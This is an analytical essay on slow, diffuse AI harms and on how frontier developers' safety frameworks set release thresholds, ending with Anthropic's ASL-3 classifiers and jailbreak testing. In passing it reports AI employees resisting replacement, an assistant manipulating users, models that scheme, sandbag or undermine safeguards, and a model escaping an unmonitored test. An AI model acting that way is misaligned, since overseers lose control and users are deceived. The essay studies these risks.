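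On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people wouldn't replace the bad systems once they understood the problem. Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, he said, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI employees are powerful enough to stop them from changing course. Only the second reason assumes that the AI employees would resist. People would depend on obedient ones too, but those could presumably help with their own replacement, at great expense.

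### Companies that need no customers

Harm can also come from systems that nobody designed as a whole. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. Its method comes from safety engineers, who draw a tree of yes-or-no questions so that every possible failure fits into a category. The questions are whether one identifiable group made the technology, whether it expected a major effect on society, whether it expected a substantial risk, whether it intended harm, and whether it was acting for a state. The answers produce six types: diffusion of responsibility, effects bigger than expected, effects worse than expected, wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation and state weaponisation.

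The tree also includes slow harms with an identifiable maker. In one story, a technology company releases an email assistant that suggests replies and explains them. The assistant learns that users accept more suggestions when it makes them nervous about the recipient, so it gradually teaches a large part of the population to keep secrets and fear giving offence. Nobody at the company wanted this, but a single company built the product and could have asked users how they felt. If its managers had learned of the damage and carried on because the product was profitable, the case would count as wilful indifference instead.

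For diffusion of responsibility, the real example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. Critch and Russell extend the idea in a story they call the production web:

1. Companies adopt software that automates management and then almost every other job, because the companies that keep human workers are slower and more expensive.
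2. Automated companies prefer to trade with one another, since this is faster too.
3. Mining, construction, freight and manufacturing companies eventually supply everything the others need, so the group can keep running without human workers or customers.
4. The group no longer has a commercial reason to look after people, and it uses up land, water and other things they need to live.

People notice, but they can't agree on when to stop it. Even in the best case, a shutdown leads to decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

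The third step is the doubtful one. Mines and factories sit on land that some government controls, and for a long time that government could cut off their power or revoke their permits. Critch and Russell answer that industries become hard to restrain well before they are self-sufficient, and point to the political influence of oil and tobacco companies. That is a good reason to expect delay, but it doesn't show that governments would keep delaying once food and water were at stake, although by then stopping would cost far more. The flash crash is also mixed evidence, because people intervened afterwards and reversed the damage.

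*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the scheme does not account for how many people took part in causing a catastrophe and does not explicitly cover the death of everyone. The number of people matters for prevention because a disaster that needs thousands of cooperating employees offers many more chances for someone to refuse or warn others than one that needs a single attacker.

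### Fragility before the shock

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative path, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock brings it down. This path doesn't require a self-sufficient industry. In her illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and badly secured household devices have given criminals a way to attack power grids and communication networks. Society still functions until a coordinated cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Unstable markets then collapse, people who have stopped trusting what they read and hear turn on each other, and governments with crises at home can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

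The earlier harms destroyed the capacity to absorb the attack. An investigator who looked only at the final step would call this misuse, the mistake Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned about in 2019.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but her scenario also requires the damage to last, and most of what the pandemic disrupted recovered.

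She also responds to the objection that so many interacting harms are impossible to predict. She agrees that the interactions are complex and argues that governments should therefore monitor them, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But she doesn't say which early signs would show that a society was close to collapse. Until someone identifies them, a regulator could record rising unemployment and falling trust every year without knowing whether collapse was near or life was merely getting worse.

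### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues describe harm that unfolds without a sudden shock. They argue that people keep economies and governments serving their interests in two ways: through deliberate control, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and by being needed. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies make coffee because people will pay for it, and people can pay mainly because companies need their work.

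If AI does the work more cheaply, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little against a company that can run without its staff. The change can speed up when people expect automation, because young people stop training for a trade they think AI will take over, and employers stop training them. The translation agency with two empty junior posts would be an early case.

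The effects then spread to politics. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. A state that raises most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens. David Duvenaud, a co-author, summed up the argument as "Life can only get so bad when you're needed" in an interview with Robert Wiblin.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may grow richer, but they lose their say over what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* presents the second outcome as a flowchart that runs from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and then to people who cannot meet their basic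 needs.

The last arrow in that flowchart leaves out many political choices. People without wages could live on shares in AI companies or on taxes paid by them. The best reply is that both depend on the state to enforce them, and the state is one of the institutions whose incentives are supposed to be weakening. Someone who lives entirely on a government transfer couldn't replace it if it stopped, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since states support many millions of them although they no longer work. But pensioners vote, and most have relatives who still pay taxes.

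Another objection is that even if people lose their jobs, humanity would not lose power as long as AI systems reliably do what their owners want. A small group of owners would hold that power. Kulveit and colleagues expect even the owners' control to become nominal, because AI labour would be too fast, extensive and complex for anyone to oversee. Their prediction depends on whether trustworthy AI systems can oversee that labour for people, which nobody has settled. Whether the owners keep control may make little difference to everyone else.

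*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe people who hardly fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and crowds broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI, and the skilled workers AI threatens may be better at organising than the weavers were. Countries also differ, so a loss of power that starts in one might never become global. The criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who does include society's capacity to correct itself but assumes it weakens with each disruption.

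Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist replacing people will lose out to competitors who don't. History gives this argument some support, since the machine-breakers' direct impact was mostly short-lived. People would probably resist, and the transition would probably be violent or uneven in places. It is much less clear whether resistance would change the outcome. That would depend partly on whether it came while strikes could still do economic damage.

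### The hot mess

In Barak's "hot mess", gradual harm comes from several problems, each survivable on its own. He mentions safety incidents that frighten people without killing many, inequality that strains society without ending democracy, and disinformation that makes politics more volatile. Policy might swing between rapid deployment and sudden restriction, so countries lose beneficial uses, such as self-driving cars, while rushing into dangerous ones, such as autonomous weapons. A nuclear power that expects AI to neutralise its arsenal would have a reason to use its weapons early.

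His example shows how harms of both kinds could make each other worse, partly through their effects on who gets computing power. Anger about job losses slows the building of data centres, so companies keep scarce computing power for their most lucrative customers, and inequality grows. After a terrorist attack, the government wants that computing power for itself. The best systems end up inside laboratories and national security agencies, and rivals have to rely on rumours about what the systems can do. Eventually one side believes it has a lead that won't last and is tempted to strike first.

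Barak thinks this is the most likely kind of bad outcome because AI will probably bring radical economic, social and political change in a short time, and such changes can combine badly in many ways. He compares it to the First World War, which none of the participants intended to become a four-year global conflict. He expects a good outcome, though, and is only guessing which bad one is most likely. *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), which came earlier, has a similar mood. In it, developers know that their models regularly scheme but keep using them because the models are so good at coding.

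Barak defines the hot mess as a catch-all for any disaster without a single clear cause, so it was always likely to rank above narrower categories. Any particular chain of events is improbable, since six steps that each have an even chance would all happen less than 2% of the time. The category can still be likely because it contains a vast number of chains, but that makes it hard to say which one to interrupt. Barak does have a practical point about misuse. An attack that kills 50 people would add little to the formula's expected loss, yet it could do most of its damage through the reaction to it.

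### A trillion-dollar attack and 7.5 million pay cuts

Invented numbers make it possible to compare the two fears. Suppose there is one attempted attack a year, a successful one would cause $1 trillion of damage, and AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 10%. The expected loss then rises by $90 billion a year, from $10 billion to $100 billion.

Now suppose AI costs 5% of a workforce of 150 million people $20,000 each per year. That is 7.5 million people and $150 billion a year, with no event for anyone to prevent. The result depends heavily on the inputs:

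| Assumption | Added loss per year |
|---|---|
| One attack attempt, chance of success rises from 1% to 10% | $90 billion |
| The same, but the chance rises only to 2% | $10 billion |
| The same rise to 10%, but with two attempts a year | $180 billion |
| 5% of workers lose $20,000 each | $150 billion |
| 3% of workers lose $20,000 each | $90 billion |

The sums show that a slow harm can cost as much as a catastrophe without looking like one. They can't establish which fear is greater, because nobody can currently measure the inputs well enough to choose between these rows.

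They also treat a fairly steady loss and a gamble as the same thing. In most years the attack does no damage, but over ten years the chance of at least one success is about 10% if each annual attempt has a 1% chance, and about 65% if each has a 10% chance. A society can adjust to a steady loss of $150 billion, but it may not recover from losing $1 trillion and a great many lives at once. MIT FutureTech, a research group, preserved this difference by asking experts to divide 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks. But the questions covered only 2025 to 2030, so a harm that takes 20 years to develop could look minor.

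The dollar figures also measure different things. Much of what the workers lose may go to others as higher profits or lower prices, so the loss to the whole economy could be far below $150 billion, or there could be a net gain. The workers would still be poorer unless someone compensated them. When an attack destroys a power grid, almost none of the loss becomes someone else's gain. Lost pay is also a poor measure of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because a worker with a generous government payment might lose no income and still lose the bargaining power that came from being needed.

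Finally, the sums are based on the two harms being independent, which Barak doubts. If mass job loss made a few more people angry enough to attempt an attack, and each attempt had a 10% chance of success, one extra attempt a year would add $100 billion to the expected loss, which is more than AI added by making the original attacker more capable.

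## How a fear becomes a release rule

Nobody yet has the numbers needed to compare the harm of a pandemic with that of a decade of lost jobs, but a developer still has to decide whether to release its next model. Developers' safety frameworks let them decide without adding up the harms. The company picks a few dangers, chooses a level of ability at which each becomes serious, and sets a release gate, which is a promise not to release a model above that level until it has certain safeguards. A fear that isn't on the list may still influence product design, but it can't stop a launch under the framework.

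*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by its publisher, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December.

### From a pathogen to a gate

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, sets out in some detail the steps from a fear to a release rule. It covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deals with lesser harms elsewhere and says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

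OpenAI begins by turning a general fear into a threat model, a specific account of who might do what, and with what result. In one threat model, for example, the attacker is anyone with a basic relevant technical background who wants to make a biological or chemical agent that experts already know about. The harm is that terrorist attacks with such agents become more likely and more frequent.

The next step is to set a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers safeguards. A model reaches the level OpenAI calls High if it gives the novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. "Counterfactual" assistance, or uplift, is help the novice couldn't have got otherwise. The fixed baseline from before ChatGPT matters because, if OpenAI compared each model with the previous year's, a series of small improvements could each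 look harmless while adding up to a large one.

OpenAI can't have someone make a real weapon with a model's help, so it tests the parts of the work that it can examine safely. Its biological tests cover five stages of making and using a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because a determined attacker might find a way round the refusals. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and decides in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached the threshold. It can follow these with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or evaluations by outside specialists. OpenAI treats any result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since somebody may later find a better way to draw them out.

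The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. If the panel concludes that a model has reached the High threshold, a second report must list the ways the harm could still happen, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that the safeguards work. The panel can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

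A High rating holds back release. OpenAI reserves the Critical level for abilities that would open up a new route to severe harm without any ready precedent, and there it requires safeguards while it is still developing the model. Version 2 applies both levels to three dangers, which OpenAI calls Tracked Categories:

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice make a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process for a biological threat without a person |
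| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or plans and executes novel attacks from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

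Loss of control is covered under the other two technical categories rather than listed separately, because a model that is good at hacking could break out of OpenAI's test environments, and one that speeds up AI research could outpace the people supervising it. If a model is rated High for cybersecurity, OpenAI must therefore also have safeguards against the model itself before using it widely inside the company.

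Besides the dangers it tracks, OpenAI lists five Research Categories, abilities that could cause or contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests for them. They are a model's abilities to act for long periods without direction, deliberately underperform in tests, survive and copy itself without help, undermine safeguards, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons.

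### Three fears against five criteria

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible.** It must be possible to identify a causal path from the AI capability to the severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for the harm.
- **Severe.** The threat model leads to harm on the scale OpenAI has defined.
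- **Net new.** Nobody could cause the harm at that scale, with those attackers or for that cost, using tools from around 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI tracks the risk that a novice could create a pathogen, so it has judged that this fear meets its criteria. Its framework contains no assessment of job loss or emotional dependence. The table's verdicts on those two come from an outside analysis of how OpenAI's wording would apply, not from OpenAI.

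| Criterion | A novice makes a known pathogen | Lasting mass job loss | Mass emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes | Passes | Passes for some harm, less clearly for severe harm |
| Measurable | Passes, through stand-in tasks | Fails | Mostly fails |
| Severe | Passes | Probably passes, if lost pay counts as damage | Unclear |
| Net new | Passes, because the attacker is a novice | Probably passes | Doubtful |
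| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes | Fails, unless the loss proves irreversible | Mostly fails |

Job loss can't easily serve as the basis for a release rule, most clearly because testing a model doesn't measure it. A test can show that a model translates a contract as well as a junior translator, but not how many junior translators agencies will then employ.

Severity is less of an obstacle. In the hypothetical case of 7.5 million pay cuts, losses of $150 billion a year would pass a total of $200 billion in the second year. But OpenAI doesn't specify whether "economic damage" means the loss to the people who bear it or the loss to the whole economy, which could be much smaller.

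People could most reasonably disagree about the last criterion. Mass job loss would take years, so it isn't instantaneous, and governments know several ways to soften it, including benefits, retraining and taxes on AI companies. On that view, mass job loss fails the criterion. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose political influence once nobody needs their work, in which case the remedies may be out of reach by the time most people want them. OpenAI asks whether a remedy is feasible, and a technically simple remedy can be politically impossible. Someone who accepts this argument should probably mark the criterion as a pass, which would leave measurement as the only clear failure.

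Emotional dependence is hard to fit into OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which counts deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. A person who gives up friends for a chatbot has lost something that matters, but the definition doesn't count that loss. If a product with a billion users contributed to grave injury in one of every 100,000, though, that would be 10,000 people, well above OpenAI's threshold. Showing that the product had contributed would still be hard, since people who are already unhappy may be more likely to seek out an artificial companion.

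Dependence is also hard to count as net new, because Replika, an AI companion app, had devoted users well before 2021. But frontier models may make such attachments stronger and far more common, and OpenAI's wording allows for a change of scale, so dependence may still qualify. Developers can measure before release whether a model flatters people or discourages them from seeing their friends, but whether this leads to serious harm depends on months of conversation with particular users. Suicide is a terrible exception, but most of the harm is gradual and at least partly reversible.

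OpenAI tracks at least one risk that is indirect, AI self-improvement. Self-improvement kills nobody by itself, but OpenAI included it because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to follow and could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. The High threshold in effect measures how much skilled work a model can do for one employer. OpenAI can measure this because it is that employer and knows how it will use the model. It doesn't know how translation agencies or accountancy firms will use it. That is a good reason for treating the two cases differently, but it concerns what OpenAI can observe, not how much harm each could do.

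### Persuasion leaves the list

The fear of AI persuasion, which is largely diffuse, was covered by a release rule for a while. The first version of the framework (OpenAI, 2023) tracked cybersecurity, weapons, model autonomy and persuasion, and graded each danger as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI allowed itself to release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. On paper, persuasion could therefore block a release just as weapons risks could.

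OpenAI reasoned mainly from cost. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a campaigner's conversation with one voter, while a model could produce content as persuasive as its abilities allow for almost nothing. A model rated medium would be about as persuasive as an opinion piece from a reputable newspaper, and OpenAI compared having one to hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce. A model rated high would match "a country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A model rated critical could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and OpenAI considered this a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

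These grades weren't only theoretical. In 2024 OpenAI tested its model GPT-4o for persuasion and rated it medium.

The second version dropped the persuasion category. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria for inclusion and that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level." It would instead handle these risks through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of people who misuse its products. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, OpenAI already had a Safety Systems team that dealt with misuse of current products such as ChatGPT, while a separate Preparedness team prepared for catastrophic risks from future models.

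OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion fails, but measurement seems the likeliest. Researchers can test whether a model's essay changes the minds of a few hundred volunteers, but it is hard to predict from that how the model would affect a country's politics. Severity is a possible reason because a stolen election has no death toll, though a weapon for controlling nation-states would be severe by any ordinary standard. Speed would explain leaving out a slow decline in public trust, but not a stolen election, since an election happens on one day and the losers can rarely get it rerun.

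The point about systemic solutions is weaker than it sounds, because pandemics need them too. OpenAI's guidelines for a model at the Critical biological level include contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. A company can therefore hold back a dangerous model while also wanting help from others.

Mowshowitz put the change at the top of his criticisms in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complaining that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. "Excluding" is a fair word for what happened to persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from the tracked dangers without adding it to the research list. OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear weapons, but it moved them to that list and promised to keep working on tests.

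Five months later, Google DeepMind had much the same research to draw on but made the opposite decision about whether manipulation belonged in such a framework. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which already had thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm reasonably expected to result. This is narrower than OpenAI's old category. A popular chatbot that slowly made its users more suspicious of one another would not meet the threshold, because nobody would be misusing the chatbot.

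OpenAI has since brought the category back. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The framework includes a table of tiers for each of the other three, describing what a model in each tier could do, but has no table for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it. That may well be right about influence campaigns, because their organisers have to use the model before anyone can catch them. But under this approach, no test result for manipulation would prevent a release.

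The same document lowers the severity threshold for legal purposes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. This covers smaller catastrophes but still excludes job loss and dependence, which don't come from a single incident. The document applies alongside the older Preparedness Framework. In announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) said the framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

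### Meta's criteria and Anthropic's looser promise

OpenAI credits Meta in a footnote for some of its criteria. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, required a danger to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI kept the wording of the last two nearly unchanged and made measurability a separate requirement. Meta had included something similar under plausibility, which required a threat scenario that people could simulate. Measurability, the criterion that most firmly excludes job loss, is therefore partly OpenAI's own addition, but job loss would already have been hard to fit under Meta's criterion about speed and remedies.

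Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its attack scenarios, and would withhold a model that gave significant uplift but fell short of that threshold. Once several companies have similar models, Meta could argue that its own doesn't uniquely enable an attack, because the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI has less room to make this argument because it uses a fixed comparison with 2021.

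Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest of these texts. Its first version, from 2023, defined catastrophic risk with much the same figures OpenAI now uses, and also required that an AI model cause the damage directly. Hardly any diffuse harm could meet that condition, because such harm always depends on what employers, voters or users do.

For the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic promised not to train or release models beyond a given threshold unless it had the matching safeguards, even if this meant pausing. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, loosened the promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and publishes goals for its safety work and regular reports on the risks its models pose and how well it is controlling them. It gave two main reasons for the change: tests had often left it unable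 to tell whether a model had reached a threshold, and stopping alone might achieve little if less careful rivals carried on.

Both reasons are awkward for anyone who defends narrow gates as the enforceable option, because they come from Anthropic, which pioneered such gates, and concern biological weapons, the danger that suits a gate best. Anthropic's policy also has thresholds for chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for the loss of jobs, although Amodei has warned about it more insistently than any of his rivals.

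### The gate moves earlier

OpenAI is now revising its framework as well. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was then developing. OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for proof that Astra was dangerous. The Frontier Governance Framework describes the same practice of treating a threshold as crossed when tests can't rule that out. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer.

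Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) conceded that the company needed a broader approach than the existing framework. Besides Astra, it cited the break-in at Hugging Face, which had happened during a test, long before any release. A rule that applies only at release cannot prevent damage that a model causes before then. In Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

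The documents that followed put checks earlier in a model's life. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal use and public release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or abandon a release if the evidence is insufficient.

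By mid-November OpenAI had still not published a third version of the Preparedness Framework. The delay is a little embarrassing, because OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It also wrote that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. Astra reached Critical before OpenAI updated the framework, and a 1 September post, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, described the required safeguards instead.

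All this work concerns attackers and models that escape control. On 30 November, though, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set out a broader aim in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, to preserve individual agency and humanity's control over its future. That overlaps with the third risk Altman listed at the Federal Reserve in 2025, a society so dependent on AI that human decision-making decays. To turn this concern into a release rule, somebody would have to work out which model behaviour in a test shows that human agency is in danger.

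### What a narrow gate is good for

If OpenAI added job loss to its framework, it would need a threshold, perhaps the ability to do half of a typical clerk's tasks, and current models would probably exceed it already. OpenAI would then have to show that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of unemployment, which it couldn't do for a product that companies buy partly to save labour. Either OpenAI would withhold its models while customers went to a competitor, or its leadership would get used to waiving the rule. The second outcome seems likelier, and it could weaken the other safety rules too, because people who routinely waive one may find it easier to waive the next.

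A narrow rule also makes a breach easier to recognise. If OpenAI released a model at the High level without a report on its safeguards, an employee could point to the missing report and raise the concern through a process the framework provides. An employee would have no such clear evidence that a company had broken a promise to be careful about society. Many people who worry about AI companies' power also would not want one of them to decide how many job losses a country should accept.

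These are good arguments, but they assume a more exact rule than OpenAI has written. Somebody still has to decide what counts as "meaningful" assistance and when a risk is "sufficiently" small. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found that version 2 explained more clearly than version 1 how tests and safeguards fit together, but concluded that the framework was a weak commitment because OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that the safeguards work. Mowshowitz, in the same critique of version 2, regretted the loss of the low and medium levels. OpenAI had dropped them because they played no part in its decisions, but he had found them useful for thinking about how dangerous a model was before it reached the top of the scale.

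OpenAI also keeps some discretion over its rules. Its leaders can reject the advisory panel's recommendation. The company may also relax its requirements if it confirms that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

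The more serious objection is that a company can come to treat what it can measure as what matters. Christiano described this as a danger of AI systems and the institutions that use them, and it applies to the developers' own safety work too. The clearest case is nuclear weapons. Few things could kill more people, but OpenAI stopped tracking them, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. There are other reasons to worry less about a chatbot helping someone build a nuclear bomb, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. Still, the list of tracked dangers isn't a reliable ranking of what could hurt people most.

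For slow harms, a reasonable alternative to a gate is to release the model, watch what happens and correct it. This fits OpenAI's general approach. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes learning from real use as well as from theory. But watching won't lead to a correction unless someone has decided beforehand what finding would force a change. OpenAI's thresholds do this for pathogens. The company could do the same for slow harms after release, for example by committing to alter a model if more than a stated share of heavy users showed signs of harmful dependence, but the Preparedness Framework has no thresholds of that kind.

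The lack of a release gate for job loss or dependence is easy to defend, but it is harder to see why neither is a Research Category. Research Categories don't have to meet the five criteria, don't block launches on their own, and exist to address the measurement problem. OpenAI does study users' emotional well-being outside the framework. But when it reviews a Research Category, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which must consider whether they justify changing the rules.

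## Safeguards built against catastrophe

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each had models that reached a threshold for catastrophic risk, or that they couldn't show were below one. Depending on the danger, they filtered a model's answers, restricted who could use it, or delayed its training.

### A trial that fell just short of the line

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections in its safety framework that it had never used before. They are meant for models that could significantly help someone with a basic science background to obtain, make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic used them because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could do this, although it hadn't established that it could. It also wanted practice with the protections before it needed them.

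The most direct evidence came from an experiment in which Anthropic gave small groups of people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had eight to ten people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. It lists no such trial at the six other companies it covers.

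The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, according to *Primers • Claude 4*. That is 2.53 times as high, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. The groups were too small to show which side of the threshold the model was on. Each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so if both were off by the full margin, the true ratio could have been as low as 1.3 or higher than 6. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) notes that Anthropic's second threshold, for "significant additional risk", was five times the control group's score. With a control score of 25%, a group would need 125% to reach it, and Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the grading scheme.

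Anthropic ran other biology tests too, with mixed results:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning to acquire a biological weapon | 2.8 times the control group's score | 2.53 times |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
| Knowledge of biological weapons, 33 questions | Matches or beats experts on 27 | Beat them on 17 |
| Designing DNA orders that get past suppliers' screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Managed a workable design or evasion, never both |
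| Four sets of laboratory research questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Opus 4 crossed the threshold in only one of these five tests, virology, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under its ordinary protections, had crossed it too. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives more weight to Opus 4's improvement on some tasks, including virus acquisition, and to outside testers' finding that its performance differed in kind from any earlier model's. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same family, scored only 1.7 times the control group's result in the planning trial and kept the ordinary protections.

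### What the filters stop, and whom they annoy

The main new measure was a pair of filters, separate AI models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic exempted some vetted organisations from the filters and paid outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting ways round them. It also tightened security around the model itself, since a thief with a copy could run it without the filters. One security control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so copying the model's very large files would take long enough to give staff time to notice.

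Anthropic tested an early version of the filters on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safeguards, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chip design. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but Claude needed 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that both figures have since fallen, to about 1% more computing power and refusals of 0.05% of harmless requests. Testers made 198,000 attempts to get past the newer filters and found one serious weakness, but no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on nearly any question.

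People can write prompts that are more inventive than generated ones. In a public challenge described in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got an answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight, spending an average of about 50 hours each. The company cautions that the filters it deployed might be easier to beat than those in the challenge, because they were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

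Anthropic expected that an effective public jailbreak would exist on at most one day in every five to ten. The argument for accepting this is that an amateur needs help with dozens of problems over weeks or months, so losing access most of the time would be a serious obstacle. Anthropic admits that its safeguards are weaker against someone who gets a good plan quickly and then works alone. Its own trial gives some reason to worry about such a person, because participants' plans improved a great deal with only two days of access to the model.

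The burden on users is also uneven, which the average doesn't show. Anthropic tried retraining a filter quickly to block newly discovered attacks. This cut the attacks' success rate from 11% to 0.53%, but it raised the false-alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. A virologist might trigger the filter every week, while someone asking for a recipe will probably never trigger it. Exemptions help users whose employers apply for them.

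No test can show that the filters have prevented an attack. Biological attacks were already very rare before the filters, so a year without one is only weak evidence that they work. Anthropic says that nobody can put a well-founded number on the risk, and it set the looser goal of putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to an attack. The tests are fairly good evidence that it has met this goal for its own models. They don't cover an attacker who downloads another developer's model and runs it without filters.

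### Is the biological threat overstated?

Sceptics say these safeguards guard against something a chatbot can't do. Much laboratory skill is manual and learned by practice. A would-be attacker also needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive to set up and hard to hide. Ho and Berg think developers' tests, which are nearly all written, don't fully address either point. They found that models had reached near-perfect scores on most published biology tests, but it is uncertain what those scores imply about what an amateur could make.

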